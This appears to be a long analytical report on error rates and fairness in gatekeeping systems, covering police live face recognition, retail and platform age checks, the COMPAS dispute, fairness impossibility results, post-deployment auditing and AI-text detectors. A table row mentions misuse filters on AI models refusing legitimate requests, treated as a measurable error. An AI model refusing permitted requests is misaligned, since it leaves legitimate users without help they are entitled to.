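
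### How many stops are correct

Statisticians call the share of stopped people whom the gate was right to stop the positive predictive value, V. Let b be the base rate, P the wrongful pass rate and B the wrongful block rate. Out of N people, the gate correctly stops N × b × (1 − P) and wrongly stops N × (1 − b) × B. N cancels, so

V = b(1 − P) / [b(1 − P) + (1 − b)B].

Suppose one passer-by in 10,000 is on a watchlist and the software recognises 90% of listed people. Among a million passers-by there are 100 listed people, and 90 of them set off a correct alert.

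| False alert rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

If a police force only just met the College of Policing's guideline of 1 in 1,000, 11 of every 12 alerts would be wrong.

People who should be stopped are much more common at an age gate. Suppose one user in five is under age, and the gate passes 10% of minors and blocks 10% of adults, which is close to the rates for ROC's first algorithm at a challenge age of 25. Of 1,000 users, the gate stops 180 of the 200 minors and 80 of the 800 adults, so 69% of its stops are correct. Its stops are far more reliable even though its wrongful block rate is 100 times the police guideline. The other 20 minors get through and make up 2.7% of the people who pass.

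### Published figures from street cameras

Western Australia Police ran a five-month trial of live face recognition that ended in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and gave nine incorrect alerts, which the police described as an error rate of 0.00065%. The campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes that calculation. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) reports 292 alerts in total, so the nine errors were 3.08% of alerts.

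Both percentages are correct. Someone about to walk past a camera can use the police figure to judge how likely a false alert is, while an officer can use the higher one to judge how far to trust an alert. Neither is based on a count of individuals, because a commuter scanned 20 times adds 20 faces to the total.

Two British police forces had similar false alert rates, but the share of their alerts that were correct differed greatly. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, or 99.5%. The cameras had scanned more than three million faces, or roughly 300,000 for each false alert. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and had one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*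 (2026). One alert is too few to establish a rate, and the figures don't show whether people on the watchlist stayed away or the cameras missed them. Still, a force whose false alert rate is as low as another's cannot assume that its alerts will be as reliable.

The base rate also varies within one police force's area. In four Manchester city centre deployments listed in Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026), cameras scanned 73,718 faces and produced 40 alerts, or about one per 1,800 faces. All 40 were recorded as correct. At Manchester Airport, with a watchlist of similar length, the system produced two alerts from 12,113 faces on one day and none on the next. If the software had the same false alert rate at both sites, a larger share of the airport's alerts would be wrong.

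When predictive value is high, it can look nearly equal across groups even if one group receives most of the false alerts. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts were for Black people. If 40% of the correct alerts were for Black people, alerts would be correct 99.0% of the time for Black people and 99.8% for everyone else.

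The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that cannot be judged without an estimate of the crowd's ethnic mix. If half the crowd were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about 5.5% of the time. If a fifth were Black, this would happen less than 0.01% of the time.

### Equal error rates with different base rates

In the next table, an age gate has the same error rates for two groups of 1,000 users each. It passes 10% of minors and blocks 10% of adults, but minors make up 10% of group A and 40% of group B.

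| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Minors stopped | 90 | 360 |
| Adults stopped | 90 | 60 |
| Share of stops that are correct | 50% | 86% |
| Minors who pass | 10 | 40 |
| Share of people passed who are minors | 1.2% | 6.9% |

An adult is equally likely to be wrongly blocked in either group, so the gate is fair by the measures an auditor would normally use. But staff who check cards will find that half the people stopped in group A are adults, compared with one in seven in group B. They may come to distrust group B's customers, including the adults. Four times as many minors also get through in group B, so the number of children harmed can differ between groups even when the error rates are equal.

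### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The best-known dispute about these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica called it biased because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

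*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both claims could be true. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Among those with no recorded reoffence within two years, she estimated from a regression that COMPAS labelled about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants high-risk.

Her explanation follows from the formula for predictive value. The ratio of wrongful stops to correct ones is (1 − V)/V. It is also (1 − b)B divided by b(1 − P). Setting the two equal and solving for B gives

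B = b/(1 − b) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − P).

Chouldechova writes this with the false positive rate in place of B and the false negative rate in place of P. If two groups have the same V and P but different base rates, B has to differ unless there are no wrongful stops. In her data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so b/(1 − b) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal V and P, the wrongful label rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9, because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants.

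The identity shows how requiring equal predictive value would change the error rates at the age gate above. If the shop wanted 70% of the people it blocks in each group to be minors, while still passing 10% of minors, it would have to block 4% of adults in group A and 26% in group B. Few people would call that fairer than blocking 10% of adults in each group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for software that gives each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions:

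- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3, for example, 30% really are positive (they will reoffend, say).
- Balance for the positive class: people who really are positive have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who really are negative have the same average score in each group.

Let y be the average score of a group's positives and x the average score of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, b, so yb + x(1 − b) = b. Rearranging gives x/(1 − y) = b/(1 − b). If x and y are the same in both groups, b must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1.

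The result applies equally to human judgements. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can be approximately met only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They do not say which condition to give up.

Their theorem does not apply directly to raw face recognition scores, because a similarity score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two photos show the same person. Chouldechova's identity applies to any gate that either stops people or lets them pass.

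### Replies to the impossibility results

One reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that if small differences are acceptable, many models can nearly equalise both error rates and predictive value, even when base rates differ moderately. They supported this with experiments on five real datasets.

A difference of a few percentage points in base rates between groups matters little for many age gates. With base rates of 18% and 22% and error rates of 10%, stops are correct 66% and 72% of the time, a gap that a shop might reasonably accept. Much smaller differences can matter for watchlists, where base rates can be tiny in both groups but several times higher in one than the other. If one person in 10,000 is listed in one group and one in 2,000 in another, the base rates differ by only 0.04 percentage points. But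 with 90% recognition and a false alert rate of 1 in 10,000, alerts are correct 47% of the time in the first group and 82% in the second. Allowing the false alert rates to differ by even two percentage points would be far too lax, because it would permit 20,000 extra false alerts per million people.

Some philosophers deny that fairness requires all these measures to be equal. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines two rooms of coins. One has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, and the other has ten at 60% and ten at 40%, so the base rate of heads is 50% in both. Someone who knows every coin's chance and predicts heads whenever it exceeds 50% will wrongly predict heads for about 10% of the tails in the first room and 40% in the second. Hedden argues that this predictor treats nobody unfairly. He concludes that, of the usual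 statistical criteria, only calibration might be necessary for fairness, although unequal error rates can still be evidence of unfairness.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, likewise rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The statistician Sharad Goel, in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect, and that calibration does little to guarantee fair decisions. He prefers to treat people with similar risks similarly. A watchlist operator could equalise false alerts by making the software less accurate for white passers-by, which would not help anyone.

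According to a response to Hedden summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden is right that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but the coin example does not fit most automated decision systems in use. It seems a poor fit for face recognition in particular. Whether a passer-by is on a list is already settled, unlike the result of a coin toss, which no predictor could make certain. The software gets it wrong because of its training, the camera or the photos. A better product could make fewer mistakes, so a gap in false alerts usually comes from a fault in the system rather than a difference between the groups.

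The choice of measure also depends on what happens to the person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. This is another reason to prioritize false alerts when evaluating a police watchlist.

Base rates can also change in response to the gate. If teenagers in group B learn that an age check usually stops them, fewer may try, and the two groups' base rates may converge. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) studies systems that change people's behaviour in this way. It finds that equalising both error rates and predictive value requires giving people in different groups different rewards or penalties for the same result, which would be hard for a shop to defend.

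These results don't justify software that mistakes members of one group for other people more often. Equal error rates are possible whatever the base rates are, and the impossibility arises only when someone also demands equal predictive value. The laboratory's test of Cognitec's software measured false positives only on searches for people who were not in the database, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the gap it found between Black women and white men.

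The results also depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. Chouldechova warns that her data identify only the reoffenders who were caught, and that US police solve just 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. A watchlist has a similar weakness, because its base rate depends on whom the police chose to list.

### Who the police search for

The risk of a false match for people in a police database depends on whose faces officers search for. The table gives the National Physical Laboratory's results for all six groups with Cognitec's software at a threshold of 0.7. It shows results first for searches spread evenly across the groups, then for searches weighted to match about 530,000 recorded arrests.

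| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates, searches spread evenly | Share of wrong top candidates, searches distributed like arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

If searches are distributed across groups like arrests, Black women's share of the wrong top candidates is about nine times their share of arrests, while white men's share is less than half their share of arrests. Searches for Black women explain only part of this. They make up 1% of searches and wrongly return someone 71.6% of the time, producing about 0.7 wrong results per 100 searches overall. But Black women are the wrong top candidate about 1.2 times per 100 searches, so a third or more of those errors must come from searches for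 people in other groups. An audit that recorded only the group of the person in the picture would attribute these errors to the wrong group.

The table supports the laboratory's remark that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the software. Changing only the mix cuts Black women's share of the errors from 37% to 9% and raises white men's from 4% to 29%.

The test database held about 30,000 photos of each group, so these shares also measure the risk to an individual photo. With searches distributed like arrests, a white man's photo was about three times as likely as a Black woman's to be the wrong top candidate. There were 68 times as many searches for white men as for Black women, so if the software had confused both groups equally often, a white man's photo would have been close to 68 times as likely to be the wrong top candidate. The software therefore raised Black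 women's risk relative to white men's roughly twentyfold.

The laboratory's remark is therefore correct, but it is a poor reason to tolerate biased software, because the two effects multiply and replacing the software removes one of them. The mix of searches reflects police decisions about which crimes to investigate and whom to suspect, so it isn't neutral either. If officers run more searches for young Black men, every young Black man in the database is more likely to be wrongly matched.

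If half of the 25,000 or so monthly searches on the national system were for people who are not in the database, and the laboratory's error rates held, the system would wrongly return about 150 Black women and 470 white men a month as the top candidate. The real numbers may be very different, because the national database is much larger than the laboratory's and has a different mix of people. A force could count the actual numbers from its own records, and the public would find them easier to judge than a false positive rate.

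### Passing the same camera every day

An error rate usually applies to one pass through a checkpoint, but many people pass through repeatedly. If the false alert rate is f and the passes are independent, the chance of at least one false alert in n passes is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The table compares someone who passes a camera twice a year, on the way in and out of a town, with someone who passes it twice a day on 250 working days.

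| False alert rate per pass | Visitor, 2 passes a year | Commuter, 500 passes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 39% |
| 1 in 5,700 | 0.04% | 8.4% |
| 1 in 57,000 | 0.004% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 470,000 | 0.0004% | 0.1% |

The top row is the College of Policing's guideline, and the middle two are the laboratory's estimates for Corsight's software with 18,000 and 1,800 photos on the list. The last row comes from the Metropolitan Police's trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the cameras scanned 470,000 faces with one false alert. Because there was only one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 84,000, which would give the commuter a 0.6% chance. The chance is smaller if the cameras are not always on. If they run one day in ten, the commuter passes active cameras 50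 times a year instead of 500.

These calculations overstate how many people receive a false alert and understate how often some of them receive one, because a person who resembles a listed face will resemble it on every pass. Suppose 10,000 commuters each make 500 passes a year and the false alert rate is 1 in 5,700, which gives about 880 false alerts a year. If the passes were independent, about 840 people would receive at least one. If all the alerts came from people who triggered one on half their passes, as one woman did in the laboratory's Corsight test, only three or four people would be affected, but each would receive about 250 alerts.

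The truth probably lies between these extremes, partly because police change their watchlists. The Croydon system deletes the image of anyone it does not match to the list. This protects privacy, but the system then cannot identify in advance the people it is likely to confuse with someone on the list. Operators should therefore report how many different people received false alerts, and how many received more than one.

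People who live or work near the cameras are scanned most often. The Metropolitan Police chose Croydon because it had a high crime rate and the force had used live recognition there before. In Manchester, the four city centre deployments took place within about three weeks. A laboratory test measures the difference in false alert rates between groups, but not how often each group passes the cameras. If one group has twice the false alert rate of another and passes the cameras ten times as often, its members will receive 20 times as many false alerts per person.

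Age gates also affect the same people repeatedly. ROC's first algorithm judged about 70% of 20-year-olds to be under 25, so a 20-year-old who bought wine every week at a shop that used it would have to show ID about 37 times a year.

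## Checking errors after the system goes live

In a laboratory test, the tester knows everyone's true age or identity in advance. Once the system is in service, the operator usually learns the truth only about people the gate stopped, and only if they stay to prove their age or identity.

| Outcome | Age gate in a shop | Street watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful block, person stays | Adult shows a card: error known | Officer checks identity: error known |
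| Wrongful block, person leaves | Looks the same as a child giving up | Depends on an operator's comparison of two pictures |
| Wrongful pass | Child leaves with the wine: error unknown | Listed person walks on: error unknown |

An operator that counts only known errors will find some wrongful blocks but almost no wrongful passes. It often can't sort these errors by group either, because finding them doesn't require a record of anyone's ethnicity.

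According to minutes published by ecda, Essex Police told the county's data ethics committee that their system deletes unmatched faces within 0.4 seconds and that they cannot determine which people the algorithm missed. Keeping millions of strangers' faces to calculate an error rate would not be justified, so an auditor needs other methods.

A trial of a live system may not assess the harm it causes. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* summarises a study of police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. The Metropolitan Police used its ten trials to look for wanted people and did not try to assess adverse effects. Officers also showed a "presumption to intervene" when the software flagged someone. If staff tend to believe the software, their agreement with an alert is weak evidence that the alert was correct.

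### Finding the errors nobody reports

In a seeded test, the tester sends people of known age or identity through the live gate. Essex Police describe regular tests like this in their April 2026 policy. Officers or staff volunteer for a "Blue Watchlist" and walk past the cameras at the start of a deployment. The force then compares the number of passes with the number of alerts.

One such test is too small to prove much, because software that recognises all ten volunteers could still be missing up to 26% of listed people. Distinguishing a recognition rate of 90% from one of 80% takes about 200 people in each group. A force could reach that total in 20 deployments with ten new volunteers from each group each time. Some should walk past later in the day, when the light and the crowd have changed, and some should have old or poor photos on the list. A shop can test its age gate in a similar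 way with adult volunteers and supervised 17-year-olds.

Seeded tests reveal little about false alerts on a short watchlist because these alerts are too rare for a few hundred volunteers to trigger. The tests also depend on the volunteers resembling the people who normally use the gate.

Another method is to check a random sample of the people who passed. Suppose an age gate passes 100,000 people a month and staff ask 1,000 of them for identification. Of these, 930 prove they are adults, 20 are found to be under age and 50 leave without showing identification. Between 2% and 7% of the sample were minors, depending on how many of the 50 who left were under age, so between 2,000 and 7,000 minors pass each month. If the gate also stops 8,000 minors a month, its wrongful pass rate (the share of minors it lets through) is between 20% and 47%. A computer should choose whom to check, because staff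 may choose people from some groups more often than others. The audit also delays about 950 adults, so an operator should repeat it only when it needs a new estimate.

This method would not work for a street watchlist. If one passer-by in 10,000 is listed, checking 1,000 people would probably find nobody on the list, and officers have no general power to demand identification. A force can instead replay its footage at a lower match threshold, as Essex Police did after their false alert in October 2024. The force keeps footage for up to 31 days but deletes the watchlist within 24 hours, so it has to plan a replay in advance or rebuild the list. For three months, it keeps a record of the search that created the list. A replay still misses people whose faces the software never detects.

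Fallback checks and appeals provide cheaper evidence, but only about people who use them. Suppose an age gate blocks 1,000 customers, of whom 600 show that they are adults, 50 turn out to be children and 350 leave. The gate wrongly blocked between 600 and 950 people. Comparing groups by proven errors can also mislead. If the gate wrongly blocks 100 adults in each of two groups, and 90 in one group can show an ID card but only 60 in the other can, the second group will appear to have a third fewer errors.

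An operator can survey a random sample of the people who abandoned a check, and should ask why they stopped and which groups they belong to. A website may have their email addresses, while a shop would need an interviewer at the door. The survey should also offer a free check by a member of staff, since a child who lied about their age to the website may lie in the survey too. Those who don't reply may be the people with the least time or the least trust in the operator, so the response rate for each group matters.

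When nobody has asked people which group they belong to, an auditor may have to estimate it. In Essex Police's equitability tests, an operator records the perceived ethnicity, gender and age of passers-by. Random mistakes in such records make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a gate wrongly blocks 2% of 800 people in group A and 10% of 200 people in group B. If the observer records one in ten people from each group as belonging to the other, the measured rates will be 2.2% and 7.5%, so group B's error rate will appear to be about 3.4 times group A's instead of five times.

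Software that guesses ethnicity may fail on the same badly lit faces as the gate, which could widen or narrow the apparent gap in error rates between groups. An auditor should ask a sample of people for their ethnicity, compare their answers with the software's guesses, and correct the error rates.

### The Essex figures since April 2026

According to Biometric Update, when the company announced that 353,000 faces had been scanned without a false match, it also reported that the software gave 173 alerts in 22 deployments, leading to 143 interventions and 57 arrests.

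At the National Physical Laboratory's rates, that many faces would produce about 62 false alerts with 18,000 photos on the list and about 6 with 1,800. The shorter list is the better comparison, because the Essex Police website gives figures for 16 deployments that seem to come from the same period, and their lists held between 1,872 and 2,645 people. Scaling the laboratory's rate to the average list of about 2,230 people gives nearly eight expected false alerts.

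If the expected number of false alerts were six, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.2%. But the laboratory's rate is based on only three people who set off false alerts, so the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 18. At 1.3, the chance of seeing none would be more than a quarter.

The mix of people may also explain much of the difference. All the laboratory's false alerts at this threshold came from Black and Asian people, and only a third of its list was white. Suppose 90% of both the crowd and the list in Essex were white, and false matches never occurred between white people and others. If error rates differed between groups as much as they did in the laboratory's test at a threshold of 40, the prediction would fall from six false alerts to about 1.7. The chance of seeing none would then be nearly one in five.

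Nobody can replace these assumptions with real figures, because the force does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. The force would also need an estimate of the crowd's ethnic make-up.

Essex Police policy defines two rates for false alerts. The system rate includes every false alert the software produces, while the operational rate leaves out those that the operator recognises as false and dismisses. "No false matches" could refer to either rate. Under the force's procedure, an operator first compares the two pictures and notifies an officer only if they seem to match. The officer then approaches the person and confirms their identity from documents or, where appropriate, with a fingerprint device.

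Thirty of the 173 alerts led to no intervention, so they were probably judged correct from the pictures alone. If six of those 30 were wrong, the live result would match the laboratory's prediction for the shorter list.

The force's own table records all 15 alerts from one deployment as correct but also lists one "incorrect intervention". Officers may have approached the wrong person after a correct alert, the alert may have been false, or someone may have entered the wrong number. Unless the "incorrect intervention" is a data entry error, someone was wrongly stopped even though the false alert count is zero.

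The force's earlier record, which Jennings gives in the equality assessment, is another useful comparison.

| | Before the pause | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 76 | 22 |
| Faces scanned | 2,586,230 | 353,000 |
| Correct alerts | 350 | 173 |
| False alerts | 4 | 0 |
| Faces per alert | about 7,300 | about 2,000 |
| Arrests | 120 | 57 |

At the old false alert rate, 353,000 faces would produce about 0.5 false alerts, so zero would be the most likely result even if nothing had improved. The new figures therefore can't show that the changes to the software and image rules reduced false alerts.

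Alerts became more than three times as frequent per face. The software may be recognising more listed people, or the force may have chosen places where more listed people go. The count of faces may also have changed, because the software now ignores faces less than 60 pixels across. Before treating the increase as an improvement, the force would need to know whether faces were counted the same way in both totals.

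The old total of faces scanned is also in dispute. The force's website lists the same four false alerts and 76 deployments but gives the total as "more than 108,000 faces", which would make the false alert rate 24 times as high as in Jennings. The larger total in Jennings is more plausible, since the October 2024 deployment alone scanned 39,401 faces. The website also equates a risk of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one false alert per 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. An auditor should ask for the log used to calculate each published rate.

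If the force counted every false alert after the restart, the true false-alert rate is probably below 1 in 118,000 faces. The evidence is much weaker for small groups. A group that made up 2% of the faces, about 7,000, could have a rate as high as 1 in 2,400. The force would have met the College of Policing's guideline of 1 in 1,000 even if all 173 alerts had been false, so meeting it is only weak evidence that the system is accurate.

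The alerts also don't show how many listed people the cameras missed. If the software still recognised 50.7% of them, as in the Cambridge test, 173 correct alerts would imply about 168 missed passes. At the laboratory's rate of 89%, there would be about 21. Blue Watchlist results for the current software would help show which estimate is closer.

The force's quarterly reviews of alerts by ethnicity will have the same limitation. Suppose 35 of the 173 alerts, or 20%, were for Black people. If Black people made up 20% of the watchlist, the alerts would show no sign of a gap. If they made up 10%, the software might be recognising them better, or those on the list might have passed the cameras more often. The force would need the ethnic make-up of its watchlist and a seeded test to tell these explanations apart.

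### Age checks on large platforms

Age checks under Australia's under-16 account rule or Britain's Online Safety Act have similar problems on a larger scale. A platform such as Roblox or Discord can count the accounts it restricts and the appeals it receives, but neither number is an error rate.

Suppose a platform closes 100,000 accounts because it believes their owners are underage. 10,000 owners appeal, and 8,000 of them prove that they are old enough. The platform could truthfully report that it reversed 8% of its closures, and a critic that 80% of appeals succeeded. If the platform decided every appeal correctly, the number of wrongful closures is between 8,000 and 98,000, because 90,000 people never appealed. Offering a random 1,000 of those people a free and easy way to prove their age would narrow the range, provided most of them accepted.

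The wrongful block rate is the number of wrongful closures divided by the number of people the platform checked who were old enough to hold an account, so even an exact count of wrongful closures is not enough to calculate it. If the platform checked 100,000 such people and closed the accounts of 2,000, the rate would be 2%, however many children it removed.

Measuring wrongful passes requires a separate source of evidence, such as an anonymous survey in schools that asks children whether they have an account and how they got it. The second question matters because a child might have passed the face check with their own face, used an older sibling's face or never been checked. Better age-estimation software would help only in the first case.

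A platform can measure error rates by ethnicity without recording every user's ethnicity. It could ask people in random samples to volunteer their ethnicity, then publish wrongful blocks, wrongful passes and unresolved cases for each group. Appeals alone would be a poor substitute for this sampling, because children from families without passports or driving licences may find it hardest to prove their age.

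### When an old test no longer applies

An update can immediately change a live system's error rates, even if the threshold stays the same. Essex Police's policy notes that numerical descriptions of faces are specific to each algorithm, so changing the algorithm means generating new descriptions from the original photos.

The policy calls for equitability testing where necessary, such as when equipment, software or algorithms are new or upgraded. The software and image settings have changed since the two evaluations, so by that standard Essex Police have good reason to test again. Yet the policy still relies on those evaluations when it states that a threshold of 55 "maintains equitable performance".

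The data ethics committee advised the force in December 2025 to plan regular tests appropriate for Essex, according to ecda. Under a practical plan, the force would run every new version on the same stored recordings of volunteers before using it, to check whether errors had risen for any group. It would then repeat the seeded test on the street, because stored recordings cannot reveal a badly placed camera or a decline in the quality of watchlist photos.

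The supplier should not have access to the stored recordings, because it could tune the software to them. The operator should require the supplier to announce every update and keep the previous version available. If the new version does worse for one group, the operator can return to the old one while the supplier investigates.

### What to tell the regulator and the public

A test protects people only if its results reach someone other than those who commissioned it. Nobody had told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) about the bias in the national police database, even though the ICO had "regular engagement" with the Home Office and police bodies. Preston and colleagues said that the system's failures had been known "for some time". The ICO heard of the findings about 14 months after police chiefs received them. At 25,000 searches a month, police and other agencies ran roughly 350,000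 searches in that time.

Checking a surprising result or fixing a fault that criminals could exploit can justify delaying disclosure by a few weeks, but not by 14 months, especially when the operator keeps using the system. A sensible rule would be to tell the regulator as soon as a test finds a serious gap at the setting in use, then publish the error rates by group within a fixed period. The notice should state the software version and threshold so that readers can tell when the results are out of date.

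A regulator's audit may not test the software itself. Biometric Update reports that the ICO audited Essex Police and found a "reasonable" level of assurance on data protection for live facial recognition, even though the force had already paused its cameras. According to Computer Weekly, the ICO also told the force in that audit to "reduce the risks" of bias and inaccuracy before using them again. A buyer who sees only the overall grade could easily mistake it for a judgement on error rates.

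In August 2026, the ICO published its findings from audits of five police forces. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The report identified these areas for improvement:

- Senior oversight, accountability and training for staff who use face recognition.
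- Making sure that staff understand their roles and responsibilities.
- Clear records of what personal information forces use, where it comes from and who receives it.
- Obtaining images for retrospective searches from appropriate sources and not keeping them too long.
- Checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of unfairness or bias.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports better compliance for live recognition than for retrospective searches. The gap matters because Angela Lipps and Alvi Choudhury were both arrested after retrospective searches, in which an officer may act on a match long after the event and without the person present to compare with the photo.

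The ICO had already gone further in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), which said all forces should routinely test for bias and discriminatory outcomes, whether they come from the technology's design, its training data or the composition of the watchlist. Testing the watchlist's composition is hard to reconcile with Essex Police's practice. The force argues that it has no policing need to hold race or gender data for everyone on a list, and that the data would not change the reasons for including anyone.

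Both points may be right, but neither addresses the regulator's concern, which is about errors rather than the reasons for listing people. The force already makes an exception to record children on its lists. It could count the people in each ethnic group when it compiles a list, keep only the totals, and delete the individual records with the list within 24 hours. If a group has only a few members, the force could combine totals from several deployments before publishing them.

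## Applying the same tests to other gatekeeping systems

Testers can calculate error rates the same way for every gatekeeping system, but only if they know the correct outcome for each person. For facial age estimation, they can look up birth dates, and for face matching, they know who is in each photo. Other gatekeeping systems assess things that nobody recorded, such as whether a student wrote an essay unaided or whether a benefit claimant meant to deceive.

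| System | What a tester can treat as the truth | Wrongful block | Threshold and base rate | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of AI-written text | Text from before ChatGPT is human; text the tester generates is not | Honest writer accused | Developer's default label; share of AI text unknown | Anyone who buys access |
| Welfare-fraud screening | An official's decision | Honest claimant investigated, delayed or refused | Risk score; fraud rate uncertain | Outsiders only if the agency agrees |
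| Hiring filter | A manager's opinion of the people hired | Capable applicant rejected | Often a rank; share of capable applicants unknown | Outsiders can send test CVs; the employer holds the rest |
| Age predicted from account behaviour | A birth date, if one person uses the account | Adult restricted | Predicted age; varies by service | Mainly the platform |
| Misuse filter on an AI model | A judgement about what the user intends | Legitimate request refused | Risk score; misuse probably rare | Anyone can send requests; only the provider sees real traffic |

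### Detectors of AI-written text

Concern that AI-text detectors misjudge non-native English writers dates from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-generated more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The misclassified TOEFL essays had low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict each next word.

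The two sets of essays also differed in topic and in the writers' ages, so language background may not explain the whole gap. A second experiment by Liang and colleagues is more convincing. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their vocabulary sound more native, and more of the American essays after their vocabulary was simplified. The detectors were thus more likely to flag work by some students who had written every word themselves than work by students who had used AI to improve their vocabulary.

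Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers with versions of the same manuscripts corrected by professional editors. They tested 13 publicly available detectors. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the data. The table shows how often five of the detectors flagged manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, when AI writing was rare enough to treat every flag as an error.

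| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Editing made MAGE less likely to flag a manuscript and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to, so detectors don't generally flag unpolished English more often. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Park and colleagues report MAGE's fall over the same period as both 9.1 and 13.0 points. Their study included no native English speakers, so it can't show how much more often detectors flag non-native speakers. Log-rank's result looks like a threshold problem, since its default cut-off flags every manuscript and is therefore useless for academic prose.

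Commercial detectors wrongly flag human writing far less often. The Decoder reports that the research group Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. The passages came from only 99 authors, so by the rule for zero errors, Pangram could still wrongly flag up to 3% of authors.

Larger tests narrow that range. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.11%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. A university that checked 50,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 10 at a rate of one in 5,000, and 1,900 at 3.8%.

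A very low overall error rate also limits how high the rate can be for any one group. If non-native authors wrote a tenth of those 5,000 abstracts, their error rate could be at most ten times the overall rate, or one in 500. At the top of the interval, that limit would be 1.1%. This is reassuring about Pangram on abstracts, but its results on student essays may differ.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that an institution first set a "policy cap", such as flagging no more than 0.5% of human writing as AI-generated, and then compare detectors under that cap. Of the detectors tested, only Pangram met this cap without losing accuracy. An institution worried about unequal treatment should apply the cap to each group of writers, not just to all writers combined.

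Pangram misses AI-rewritten text much more often than it wrongly flags human writing, and its miss rate varies by field. It missed 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. The rate also depended heavily on which language model rewrote the text, so a rate measured this year may not hold for next year's models.

### When AI editing is allowed

Many institutions let writers use AI to polish their prose, so whether an AI detector's flag is an error depends on the institution's rules as well as on who wrote the text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* by having an AI model polish the prose of 642 published abstracts.

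| Abstracts flagged | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–15, original | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–15, AI-polished | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| 2023–25, original | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–25, AI-polished | 80.1% | 48.5% |

A journal would count the flags on polished abstracts as correct if it bans AI editing, and as wrongful blocks if it allows such editing. Writers who use AI only to correct grammar may be flagged less often, because the rewriting of these abstracts went further than that.

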